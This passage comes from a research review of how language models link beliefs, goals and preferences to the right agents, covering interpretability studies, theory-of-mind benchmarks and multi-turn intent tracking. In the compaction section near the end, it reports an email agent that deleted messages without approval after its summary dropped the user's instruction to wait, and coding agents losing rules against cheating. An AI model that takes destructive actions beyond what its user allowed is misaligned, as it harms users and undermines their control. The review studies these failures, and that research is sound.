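- Patching only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31.
- Patching both worked from layer 10 onwards.

Neither patch worked alone between layers 24 and 31. Prakash and colleagues infer that the model matches a pointer to an address in these layers, so changing only one of them makes the match fail. Each patch could also fail on its own if the model copied the information gradually over those layers, so this evidence is weaker than the beer result.

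The payload's contents are also uncertain. It may hold Carla's ordering ID, which the model could use to look up what she did. The model did worse when the researchers stopped the visibility sentence from attending to the part of the story about Carla, which supports this proposal. They call it speculation, because stories with only two characters can't settle it.

### Does it hold for real false beliefs?

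In CausalToM, a character who misses an event has no belief about it, rather than a false belief like Bob's in the café. The existing benchmark BigToM does include false beliefs. In one of its stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't.

Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on BigToM with Llama-3-70B. This time they copied the final token's activity between unrelated stories, and in layers 33 to 51 the model again switched to the other candidate in the original story, such as from almond milk to oat milk. The CausalToM stories all follow fixed templates, so the pointer found there could have been just a position in the text, and this result helps rule that out. Patching the sentence about what the character saw gave results much like those in CausalToM.

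The model seems to use the same kind of procedure for both sets of stories, but it represented the information in different directions of the residual stream, so a tool built to read pointers in one set might fail on the other. Prakash and colleagues call their BigToM evidence preliminary.

Each main experiment used 80 short cases that the model had answered correctly, so the results are better evidence of how it succeeds than of why it fails. With three characters, all three models could still answer when nobody observed anyone else, but none could consistently answer when the story specified who observed whom. Two characters are also too few to test for the weakness Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, that pointers based on order become imprecise in the middle of a longer list. The stories also state explicitly who could see what, which readers of ordinary text often have to infer.

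### Stored, or worked out when asked?

A model could store "Bob believes that the cup contains coffee" as soon as the story gives Bob that belief. Or it could store who did what and who saw it, and work out Bob's belief when a question requires it.

The lookbacks fit the second description better. At "beer", the model records that Bob, the bottle and beer go together. It could use the same record to answer who filled the bottle, and Prakash and colleagues found nothing there that marks it as a belief. What Bob learned by watching Carla takes effect when the model processes the question. But the visibility sentences came at the end of each story, so the model had little opportunity to store an updated belief before the question.

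Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, compared beliefs that a text states with beliefs that a reader has to infer:

- **Stated:** Anna believes the cup is blue.
- **Inferred:** Anna paints the cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so she thinks it is blue.

Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer about 99% of the time in the tested Qwen and Mistral models. Adding a sentence about what Anna saw hardly ever changed the answer about her stated belief. So the models take stated beliefs from the text and derive unstated beliefs from who saw what. This test changes only the text, so it doesn't show when or where in the model unstated beliefs are derived.

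Stated and inferred beliefs end up in much the same form. Steele and colleagues searched for a few directions in the model's activity that they could patch, leaving the rest alone, to change the colour the model attributed to a character. Directions found with stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, with at least 74% of their full effect in the models without instruction training. In an instruction-trained Qwen model, the effect in one of these two cases fell to 47%.

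They call these directions a value slot. Unlike Bogdan and Lindsey's slots, it doesn't belong to a particular entity. They tested whether it also marks a colour as believed rather than real, using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Directions found with questions about Anna's belief controlled answers about the real colour almost as strongly as answers about her belief. A probe perfectly distinguished colour words in the belief sentence from those in the reality sentence, but the model's selection between the two colours happened outside the value slot.

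The model makes that choice at the end of the question, using another small set of directions that Steele and colleagues call a router. Given the text about Anna's cup, the model completed "The cup is" with the real colour, red. The researchers then copied in the router's part of the activity from a text about someone's belief that a different object was a third colour, such as green. The model now answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be. As with the beer, this answer matched neither the original answer nor the colour in the other text, so the copied activity was an instruction to use the belief and did not specify a colour. This worked in every case in all three model families, and the models never answered with the third colour. Removing the router in an OLMo model, without copying anything in, cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero.

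So the model stores the believed and the real colours in much the same way, and picks one when it answers. The router may be closely related to the pointer in a lookback, but Steele and colleagues have not tested whether it works by directing attention. Their models have 7 or 14 billion weights, and their texts follow a few templates. One control also failed in the Qwen models, because copying in the belief router sometimes disrupted an answer that was already about the belief.

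### A switch that also works for photographs

This mechanism may not be specific to representing minds. *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the team's companion study of smaller models, found that directions trained to switch between reality and one alternative also worked for others. These alternatives included beliefs, fiction, the past and hypothetical situations, and belief did not stand out among them.

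Sahin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing beliefs with photographs and computer code. A copied list in Python keeps its old values when the original list changes, like the outdated photograph in the children's test described earlier. A second name for the same list gives the new values. The researchers looked for attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B that respond to whether a record is out of date.

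The researchers found such heads mainly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48, below the heads that retrieve the answer. Many of the same heads mattered for all three tasks. When the researchers pushed 22 of these heads in the direction that signals an outdated photograph, the model's answers about beliefs moved towards the outdated value. This direction had a slightly larger effect than the one taken from belief stories. A direction taken from code had about three quarters of the effect. Transfer the other way was weaker, and belief directions had only 36% of the effect that code's own directions had on code.

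Adding the false-belief signal also made the later heads attend mostly to an object's old location instead of its current one.

But a signal that a record is out of date doesn't identify whose record it is. The signal was enough in Sahin and colleagues' belief stories because the questions were about one character, who could have either of two values in mind. Suppose Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, and a third character thinks it is in a drawer. Both beliefs are out of date, so a signal to use the old value could not distinguish them. CodeLlama's "removed" tag had a similar problem, because it did not record which box the object had left. To tell the two beliefs apart, a model would also need an address that includes the holder, as in a lookback. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms work together: the signal selects the old or current value, and a lookback finds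 the right token. Nobody has yet tested this with several characters who are wrong in different ways.

### Probes for two points of view

Earlier work tested whether a probe could read a character's belief directly. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B stories from BigToM, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They trained probes on each attention head's activity at the end of the statement to predict whether the statement was true in the story and whether the main character would think it was true.

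Many heads carried information about the first question. For the second, most did no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads carried information about both. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later found similar information in a model that processes characters' movements around a simple grid.

Zhu and colleagues call the first point of view the model's own belief, which is generous because the label came from the facts of the story. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to testing what a model represents as true. Models that played historical figures gave answers that fitted the role, while their internal representations of the facts stayed largely the same. Training a model to take on a character began to change those representations, most clearly in larger models.

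Zhu and colleagues tested whether these heads affect answers by shifting the heads' activations in the direction for "the character believes this, but it is false". The table shows accuracy on questions about what the character believes.

| Model | Character is right | Character is wrong | Both versions of a story correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, pushed | 85% | 66% | 58% |
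| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, pushed | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Mistral improved considerably. DeepSeek answered more false-belief questions correctly but got barely more complete pairs right, so the push may mostly have made it give the outdated answer more often. A push towards the character's belief alone had no useful effect in Mistral.

These probes can't show that the model had stored a belief while processing the story. They measure its activity only after it has processed a specific statement, so it could have computed at that point whether the character would agree. Zhu and colleagues found that the words that most influenced the relevant directions described the character's desires and first actions, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed that event. A model would need much of this information to infer the character's belief from who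 saw what.

Models also seem to represent other people's beliefs less stably than the facts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes follow-up work in which irrelevant changes to the prompt altered the representation of a character's belief but had little effect on the representation of the facts. Representations of beliefs improved with model size and instruction training.

### Beliefs about beliefs

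The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" has two layers of belief, but a single event answers it if Amy and Ben watched the cake's last move together. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote stories in which each added layer depends on a different event. They found that only 2.5% of an older benchmark's four-layer questions depended on four separate events.

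You and colleagues then blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph at a time in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. When the answer was correct, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event typically cut its probability by a factor of about 180,000 in Qwen3 and by a factor of millions in Gemma. Hiding a paragraph that supported only a shallower belief typically cut it by less than half. The models seem to get the answer almost directly from one event, rather than building up the belief level by level from separate events.

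That works only if the models pick the right event. On four-layer questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and half of Qwen3's would have been right for a question with fewer layers. For example, when asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, a model might answer as if the question had stopped at Carol. Across errors of this kind at all depths, the paragraph that the shallower belief came from had the largest effect on the answer in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen3's. Hiding the paragraph the model should have used made almost no difference.

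On two-layer questions, most wrong answers gave Ben's own belief instead of what Amy thought Ben believed. A reader makes the same mistake by concluding that Ann wants coffee after hearing that Bob believes she does. The models had to answer without written reasoning. Allowing it raised the average score of four frontier models on four-layer questions from 20% to about 60%.

Steele and colleagues looked in smaller models for nested beliefs, meaning what one person thinks another believes. In Qwen2.5-7B, nested beliefs used the same value slot as ordinary beliefs. In Qwen2.5-14B, choosing the nested belief required a separate router. If both results hold more widely, a model would need a different router for each depth of nesting, and errors like Gemma's could come from using a router for too shallow a level. Both ideas are guesses, since each result comes from a single model.

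### What about goals?

Researchers have done much less of this work on goals. Sahin and colleagues did not test desires or intentions, and they expect their mechanism to matter only where a task involves a mismatch between two situations. Wanting tea when there is none is a mismatch of a sort, but the desire is not a record of facts that have since changed.

*CoSToM* (2026) examines desires and intentions as well as beliefs, using two copies of a language model. The first reads a dialogue, and the researchers transfer its activity at one layer to the second, which then answers questions about what the speakers believe, want or intend. If the second copy answers correctly, the transferred activity must have held the necessary information. But the second copy could infer a goal from transferred information about what the speakers said, so a correct answer doesn't show that the first copy had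 represented the goal as a goal.

CausalToM could be adapted fairly easily to include goals. All its questions are about beliefs, so the address needs only a character and an object. But if Ann wants tea and believes that the waiter is bringing her coffee, an address without the attitude would match both drinks. Patching could then show whether the address includes "wants" or "believes", or whether the model uses the attitude only when it selects its answer, as Steele and colleagues' models do with belief and reality.

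## How reliably do models track what other agents know and want?

Tests on short stories with two characters, like those Prakash and colleagues used, are weak evidence of how often models succeed in ordinary conversations, where people come and go and nobody states what each of them missed.

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, built a test from 256 conversations of this kind. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model reads the whole conversation, so it has information that Kailey lacks. It then answers several questions about the same fact:

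- **Belief:** What breed does Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- **Answerability:** Who could correctly say what breed the dog is? The model answers once with a list and once with yes or no for each person.
- **Access:** Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? The model again gives a list and separate yes-or-no answers.

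All the answers depend on who was there when Linda mentioned the breed. Under the strict score, a scene therefore counts as correct only if the model gets every question right, not including the one it answers in its own words.

In 2023, GPT-4 managed this for 12.3% of scenes, and 26.6% when it reasoned in writing first. People managed it for 87.5%. In a 2026 rerun on 174 scenes, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%.

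These comparisons are rough. The rerun used a language model to mark the answers, while the original used text matching, so some of the improvement may come from fairer marking. The human score comes from only 32 scenes, of which people got 28 fully correct, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. People probably still beat GPT-5.5 on this test, but perhaps by much less than 20 points.

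The available scores for the models that have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from other tests. You et al. asked simple belief questions, such as where Amy thinks the cake is. When the models had to answer immediately, GPT-6 Sol was right 92% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 70%. Both exceeded 90% when they reasoned step by step. On beliefs nested four deep, GPT-6 Sol's immediate answers were right 32.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for people, who could not reread the stories.

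### Why lists are harder than yes or no

In FANToM, GPT-4 scored about 90 out of 100 when asked about each person separately whether they knew a given fact, but it listed exactly the right people only 36% of the time. Some of that drop is expected, because a list is correct only if every person on it is judged correctly and no one is left out. A scene involves about four people on average, and a model that judged each one correctly 90% of the time would get all four right in about 66% of scenes if its errors were independent.

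A large gap still remains, and the form of the question may explain much of it. A yes-or-no question names the person, so the model only has to check what that person heard, and a guess is right about half the time. To write a list, the model has to go through the participants without being prompted. In the rerun, the newer models also did better when choosing between two beliefs than when listing people. Humans did about equally well on both, scoring 94% and 91%.

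Models seem to have shifted from including too many people to leaving people out. In 2023, their errors were mostly listing people who had not heard the fact. Written reasoning made this less common, but most models then left out more of the people who had heard it. GPT-5.5 also tended to leave people out. In one scene, it was too cautious about what a participant called Cash had learned from an exchange he was present for, apparently because nobody stated it outright.

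### A latecomer and a mistaken identity

The older kind of error still occurs. In one conversation, Josue talks about how volunteering in an Ecuadorian village made him rethink what matters to him. Nathaniel arrives afterwards and talks about an experience of his own. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew Josue's story.

The model may have failed to link Nathaniel with his late arrival, or it may have made that link but assumed that everyone in the group knew anything said to the group. Asking whether Nathaniel was there when Josue spoke would help distinguish these explanations, but FANToM has no such question.

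Some official answers are also doubtful. In another scene, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, since she was absent when he explained it. The model answered that he believes she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The model's answer is reasonable, and arguably better than the official one.

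The confusion in the scene probably comes from how Kim and colleagues generated the conversations. They used an older model, InstructGPT, and whenever a character joined, their prompt described the character as coming back. If Collin's greeting was a mistake, InstructGPT had mixed up two people, and the newer model lost a point for reading the text literally.

### Does GPT-4o have a consistent theory of how people act?

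A model could do well on questions about who knows what without any stable account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested for such an account with a character, Jason, who stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. GPT-4o was told which fruit was in each container, which fruit Jason believed was there, and which fruit he liked. It then had to predict which container he would open. The researchers ran all 243 combinations.

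GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a simple program that weighs beliefs, desires and effort as a person would. This is fairly weak evidence, because the program chooses the box 85% of the time. However, GPT-4o agreed less well with a rule that always chooses the box.

The researchers then replaced the fruit with films. The character can see one film in 5 minutes or another in 90 minutes, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every fruit case has a matching film case, so a model with one general theory should treat the two alike. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the character's action and asked it to infer what he believed or liked.

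| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between fruit and films |
|---|---|
| What he will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes | 0.78 |
| What he likes | 0.18 |
| What he believes and likes | 0.39 |

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of other minds. However, their fruit and movie settings are not quite equivalent. Someone who likes apples and dislikes oranges can take just an apple from a mixed box, but someone who likes action and dislikes romance has to watch both in an action romance. A person with a good theory of mind might therefore answer differently in the two settings.

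The last experiment avoids this problem by checking for consistency within each setting. Suppose GPT-4o sees Jason walk to the basket and infers that he dislikes apples. If it is then told that he dislikes apples, it should predict that he walks to the basket. The strict version of this check uses Bayes' rule,

$$P(m\mid a,n)\propto P(a,n\mid m)\,P(m)$$

where $m$ is the mental state to be inferred, $a$ is the action and $n$ is the character's other mental states. A more lenient version only requires that the inferred state, fed back to GPT-4o, leads it to predict the action it was meant to explain. GPT-4o fell short on both versions in both settings.

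These results are from November 2024 and cover only GPT-4o, so they provide little evidence about current models. They also provide little evidence about binding, because each prompt has only one character, Jason. GPT-4o could have mixed up the two containers, but it could not have confused Jason with another character.

### Helping, hindering and private goals

GPT-4o's answers about what the character liked carried over worst from fruit to films, yet most theory of mind tests focus on beliefs and knowledge. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) is an exception. It has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 interactions between two agents, shown in text and video. Some are about whether one agent is trying to help or hinder the other, and others about what one agent thinks the other wants.

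*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same words support opposite conclusions about a speaker's goal, depending on what she believed. Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. She was trying to help if she believed the magazine was in the cabinet, but she was probably misleading him if she believed it was on the table.

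Liao and colleagues built a system around GPT-4o that keeps a separate record of what each agent has seen, heard and done. It also identifies which mental state each possible answer attributes to which agent. The full system scored 92.6% on MuMA-ToM. Without the second feature, its accuracy on questions about helping and hindering fell from 84% to 68%. On 300 questions about what one agent thinks the other wants, the full system scored 97%, compared with 76% for a simpler method that matches evidence directly to the answers.

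The high score on the last kind of question may overstate how well systems track beliefs about another person's goal. Each option pairs such a belief with a matching intention, so a system that has worked out whether Jessica was helping can rule out some options without tracking what she thought Kevin wanted.

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models control agents that must cooperate in a simulated house. Each agent has private information and can send only a few messages. In some tasks, each also has a private goal, so its partners have to allow for the time it may spend on that goal. The researchers kept only tasks that the agents could complete when each had all the private information, so failures should not come from difficulty moving around or handling objects.

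On the standard tasks, Gemini Pro succeeded in 53% of attempts when all goals were shared and 22% when agents also had private goals. Gemini Flash's success rate fell only from 44% to 41%. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although they answered an average of 45% of questions about a partner's knowledge correctly.

Juneja and colleagues present this as a gap between reporting what others know and acting on it. But they generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that similar models had failed to complete, which helps explain the zeros. On the standard tasks, Gemini Pro showed the opposite pattern, succeeding in 39% of attempts but answering only 27.5% of the questions correctly. None of the questions were about what a partner wanted.

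Over weeks of group conversation, an assistant also depends on a memory system that stores notes. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) calls memory for several users "far from solved" because current systems discard much of the structure of group conversations when they store them. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) keeps exact quotations linked to their speakers, as well as notes on each person and on the group. With a large model writing the notes, the system answered 71% of 305 questions correctly.

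### Where in the process do newer models fail?

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and examined separately the steps between reading about events and acting on them. In one task, two agents look for objects in a house. At 218 points, each model had to state the facts, what each agent had learned about where things were, and what each agent now believed. In one condition, the researchers told the model what each agent had learned and asked only what each agent believed.

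| Model | Facts | What each agent had learned | Beliefs | Beliefs, with the previous step supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 92.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0% | 86.5% | 94.7% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Supplying this information removed almost three quarters of Claude's errors about beliefs. Claude was wrong in 36% of cases where an agent's belief should have stayed the same because the agent had learned nothing new, and in 8% of cases where the belief should have changed. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 4% of the first kind of case and 16% of the second. Both models still completed 95% of the household tasks, since a good decision often depends on just one of the beliefs.

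A second task is closer to tracking what several people want. Five people have to schedule five meetings around existing appointments, which are either fixed or movable with a penalty. Only some of them learn that a movable appointment has become fixed. Claude stated everyone's beliefs perfectly, although each person had beliefs about 80 calendar entries. That is far more than the small models described earlier could track, but most entries were the same for everyone and Claude could reason before answering.

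Claude found the cheapest plan, given what the proposer knew, in only 68% of matched cases. Supplying the correct beliefs raised its score from about 69% to 77–81%, depending on the format. So Claude sometimes failed to use beliefs it could work out, and the remaining errors look like ordinary planning mistakes.

### How many of these are binding failures?

As the first section explained, a model can lose the pairing between an entity and its belief or goal, swap it with another entity's, or keep it but not use it. It can also make a wrong inference about what an entity believes or wants. Most of the errors in this section could fit more than one of these descriptions.

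| Error | Kind of failure it fits best | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 credits Nathaniel with Josue's story | Wrong inference | A lost link between Nathaniel and his late arrival |
| GPT-5.5 leaves out people who heard something | Wrong inference | Losing track of who was present |
| GPT-4o's inferences about Jason don't fit its own predictions | Wrong inference | Confusing the two containers |
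| Claude Opus 5.5 misstates agents' beliefs in the house | Lost, swapped or unused link between an agent and what it learned | Wrongly inferring what an agent could see |
| Claude Opus 5.5 knows the beliefs but plans badly | Pairing intact but not used | Ordinary planning errors |
| Teams of agents withhold information or ignore a partner's limits | Pairing intact but not used | A lost pairing, or poor planning |

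The evidence so far doesn't show that any of these errors is a binding failure. Claude's errors in the house come closest, because Claude had the facts right and improved greatly when it received a record of who had learned what. You et al. found something similar when models recorded who had witnessed each event and a program answered from those records. Correcting the records raised accuracy from 73% to 100% on 90 questions. But to write such a record, a model has to infer who noticed what as well as avoid confusing one person with another.

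*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) varied the number of characters in stories of 100 events, with almost no effect on how well GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 answered simple belief questions. This is evidence against the idea that models make errors simply because they lack the capacity to track many characters. However, most of the added characters were not involved in the relevant events, so they may not have competed with the right answer.

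To show a binding failure, researchers would need a control condition that requires the same inference but has no other agents with competing beliefs or goals. Suppose four café guests each ask for a different drink, and the text also mentions four drinks that nobody wants. In the control version, only Ann asks for a drink, and the other seven are mentioned in passing. If a model can say what Ann wants in the control but not in the original, it can infer her goal, but the other guests' goals interfere. If its wrong answers name other guests' drinks more often than the unwanted ones, it is mixing up who wants what and not just guessing.

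A third version could replace what each person wants with a fact that involves no minds, such as which drink is on whose tray, much as Sahin and colleagues compared beliefs with photographs. If the model made the same errors, the problem would be with binding in general rather than with goals in particular.

The existing tests can't be reanalysed in this way. In Yin and colleagues' scheduling task, for example, a model that wrongly says an uninformed person knows an appointment's new status may have used either the facts or an informed colleague's belief. The Sally-Anne story has the same ambiguity.

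## Do binding failures make a model lose track of what its user wants?

Suppose Ann and Bob share an assistant that orders food and drink for their office. It has to link each request to the person who made it, so that Ann gets tea and Bob gets coffee. It has to link each constraint to the task it governs, since Bob's "no nuts" applied only to the cake for Thursday's meeting. If Ann switches from tea to juice in March, it also has to link each preference to the period when she held it. Any wrong link could lead to a wrong order, but assistants also lose track of what people want for reasons that have little to do with binding.

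### Details that arrive one at a time

People often leave details out of a request and add them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One was a math problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then gives at most one detail per message.

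Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by 39% on average. When the models got the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording did not cause most of the drop.

The team ran every conversation ten times. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could usually combine the details, then, but did so unreliably, which is hard to explain by a fixed limit on how many details they can bind. Laban and colleagues put much of the blame on answering too early. A model fills the gaps with guesses and then holds on to its first answer when the real details arrive. (The next section looks at how models mix up their own words with the user's.)

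### Requests that change

In that experiment, the user only added information. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer models on conversations in which the user also revised details or switched to a related task, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table. With two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 99% to 80.5%.

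Switches caused most of the drop in performance. Two added details alone lowered GPT-5.5's score by 3 percentage points and two revisions alone lowered it by 2, but two switches lowered it by 11.5. The small drop from revisions fits the earlier finding that newer models handle overwritten values well. A switch is harder because some of the old details carry over to the new task and others don't.

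After each message, Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right at least 96% of the time after additions and revisions, but only 89% after one switch and 82% after two. This is fairly good evidence that the model had trouble linking constraints to tasks, although it could also have answered wrongly because it misunderstood the new task.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that the user considers and then rejects. In one example, a customer who is buying four bags asks about buying two, then decides to keep four, so the correct total is unchanged. The table shows accuracy over 414 tasks for two of the eight models in the main experiment.

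| | Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 87% | 95% |
| One message, with a rejected change | 69% | 93% |
| Details spread over several messages | 49% | 61% |
| Spread out, with a rejected change | 30% | 58% |

The rejected change lowered the small Qwen model's accuracy by about 19 points either way, and Claude's by only 2 or 3. When a rejected change caused a new error in the longer conversations, the answer contained the rejected content about 60% of the time. The model had kept both values but treated the wrong one as current, much like the stale bindings described earlier. More rejected ideas lowered accuracy further. Four in a row reduced four models' average accuracy by 21 points, compared with 8 for four harmless clarifications.

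Spreading out the details lowered Claude's score far more, by about 34 points, but that figure may be inflated. On database queries, five very different models all scored between 42% and 43% when the details were spread out, which looks more like a ceiling in the test than a shared weakness. In Tack and colleagues' database test, adding details gradually lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 4 points.

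### A change that nobody states

Sometimes a user's preference changes without the user saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. In the test, a model reads six months of simulated conversations with a user like her, about 163,000 tokens on average, and chooses which of five replies suits the user best. When a preference has changed, one of the replies usually suits the old preference.

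Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main experiment, with 53%. There are three possible explanations for such low scores:

- **Binding:** the model has both preferences but links the wrong one to the present.
- **Inference:** it never works out that the new job implies a new preference.
- **Weight:** it notices the change but gives too much weight to what the user said first.

If binding or weight explained the errors, models would tend to choose the old preference. They chose it in 29% of their wrong answers, only slightly more than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. The other 71% matched neither the old preference nor the new one. The models were only 2.7 points worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

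A smaller experiment suggests that models have trouble inferring a user's new preference. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history, so finding the right passage was not the main difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised their scores to 49% and 69%. A model has to infer the new preference before it can link that preference to the present.

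The inference is not always safe, however. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about preferences that an upcoming event might affect. Large changes in several of those preferences followed only 17.5% of the events, so an assistant that stuck with the old preference after a user's promotion might often be right. The test questions seem reasonably fair, since at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 sampled questions.

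### Whose preference, and for which task?

A user may also mention someone else's preference. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes two versions of a conversation in which a user who has become interested in jasmine tea later buys more, either because the user loves it or as a birthday present for a sister who loves it. A memory system that stored only "jasmine tea, loves it" would not record which of them loves it. Records with explicit fields for such distinctions preserved them better than plain notes did.

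Current memory systems tend to discard the structure of group conversations, so they may store a wish without recording whose it was. The model then can't recover that information later, however well it binds wishes to people.

Models can also apply a preference to tasks the user never meant it for. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) built CUPID, a set of 756 interaction histories in which a user's preferences depend on context. The models had trouble telling which earlier context was relevant to a new request. Their precision, the share of inferred preferences that were correct, was below 50%.

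*Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports that four of five models left critical information out of answers on unrelated topics 5 to 14 percentage points more often when a stored note said that the user gets anxious easily, finds numbers and forms difficult, and needs gentle language. This is only partly a binding failure, because the note didn't link these needs to particular tasks, but a sensible reader would still have included the critical information.

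### Rules that vanish from a summary

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job approaches that limit, the software around the model usually replaces the earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. These summaries tend to keep the goal and the progress so far but often drop standing instructions.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment inspired by a reported incident in which emails were deleted. The user asked an agent based on GPT-OSS-120b to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to." Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, a neutral message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had omitted the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30.

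Wang and colleagues then tested other summarisers on chat, tool use and research. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the standing instructions. That figure may be too high, since the measure counts any instruction that appears in the summary, even if it is no longer attached to the right task.

More capable models have the same problem. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary dropped about one rule on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but a rule from the user may exist only in the conversation.

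*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that five models broke no rules when given either the full text or a shortened version that kept the rules. Violations rose substantially only when the shortened version left the rules out. These failures do involve lost pairings, but the pairings are lost from the text, not in the model's internal activity.

### Does it help to repeat what the user wants?

The simplest remedy is to restate the user's wishes. The last column of the table shows how the same model did without the difficulty.

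| What researchers restated or added | Test | Without | With | No difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All details, at the end | GPT-4o, details spread out | 59% | 77% | 91% |
| All details so far, in every message | GPT-4o, details spread out | 59% | 65% | 91% |
| The current request, in every message | GPT-5.5, database queries after switches | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| "Don't act until I tell you to" | Inbox sessions with no unapproved deletions | 70% | 87% | 100% |

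Repetition raises scores in all four tests but never recovers all the lost points. In the first row, the last message to GPT-4o listed everything it needed. The model scored 91% when it saw such a list on its own, so the remaining 14-point loss must come from the earlier conversation, perhaps from its own wrong answers. In the third row, the researchers supplied the correct request, and GPT-5.5 recovered 10 of the 15 points it had lost. Losing track of the request may therefore explain about two thirds of the loss from switching tasks, though repetition could also help by drawing attention to the request.

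In 13 sessions, the inbox agent still deleted emails after the user had repeated the instruction. In the session that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, so the repeated instruction conflicted with a false goal.

A separate written record works better for standing instructions. Wang and colleagues used a tool that extracts these instructions from the conversation and adds them to the summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived, and models followed them in 93% to 96% of tests. But a record only helps if the model uses it. In *HabitusMem*, one agent correctly answered one out of ten questions about withdrawn preferences and another answered two, although the record marked those preferences as withdrawn. A record also can't contain what nobody has inferred. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini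 4 Argon did worse when they answered from their own notes on the relevant *HorizonBench* conversations than when they read the conversations directly.

Training can also help. Chen and colleagues trained four models to answer a long conversation as they would answer a clean statement of the user's final request. Accuracy rose by 11 points on average, although Qwen3-8B got worse at maths problems that included a rejected change.

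### How often is the request itself the problem?

All these experiments were designed to make models fail, so they provide little evidence of how common such failures are. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. About half contained some friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress.

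| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| A vague request | 18.8% |
| A vague request that the model then misread | 42.0% |
| The model alone, such as a missing ability or an invented fact | 38.6% |

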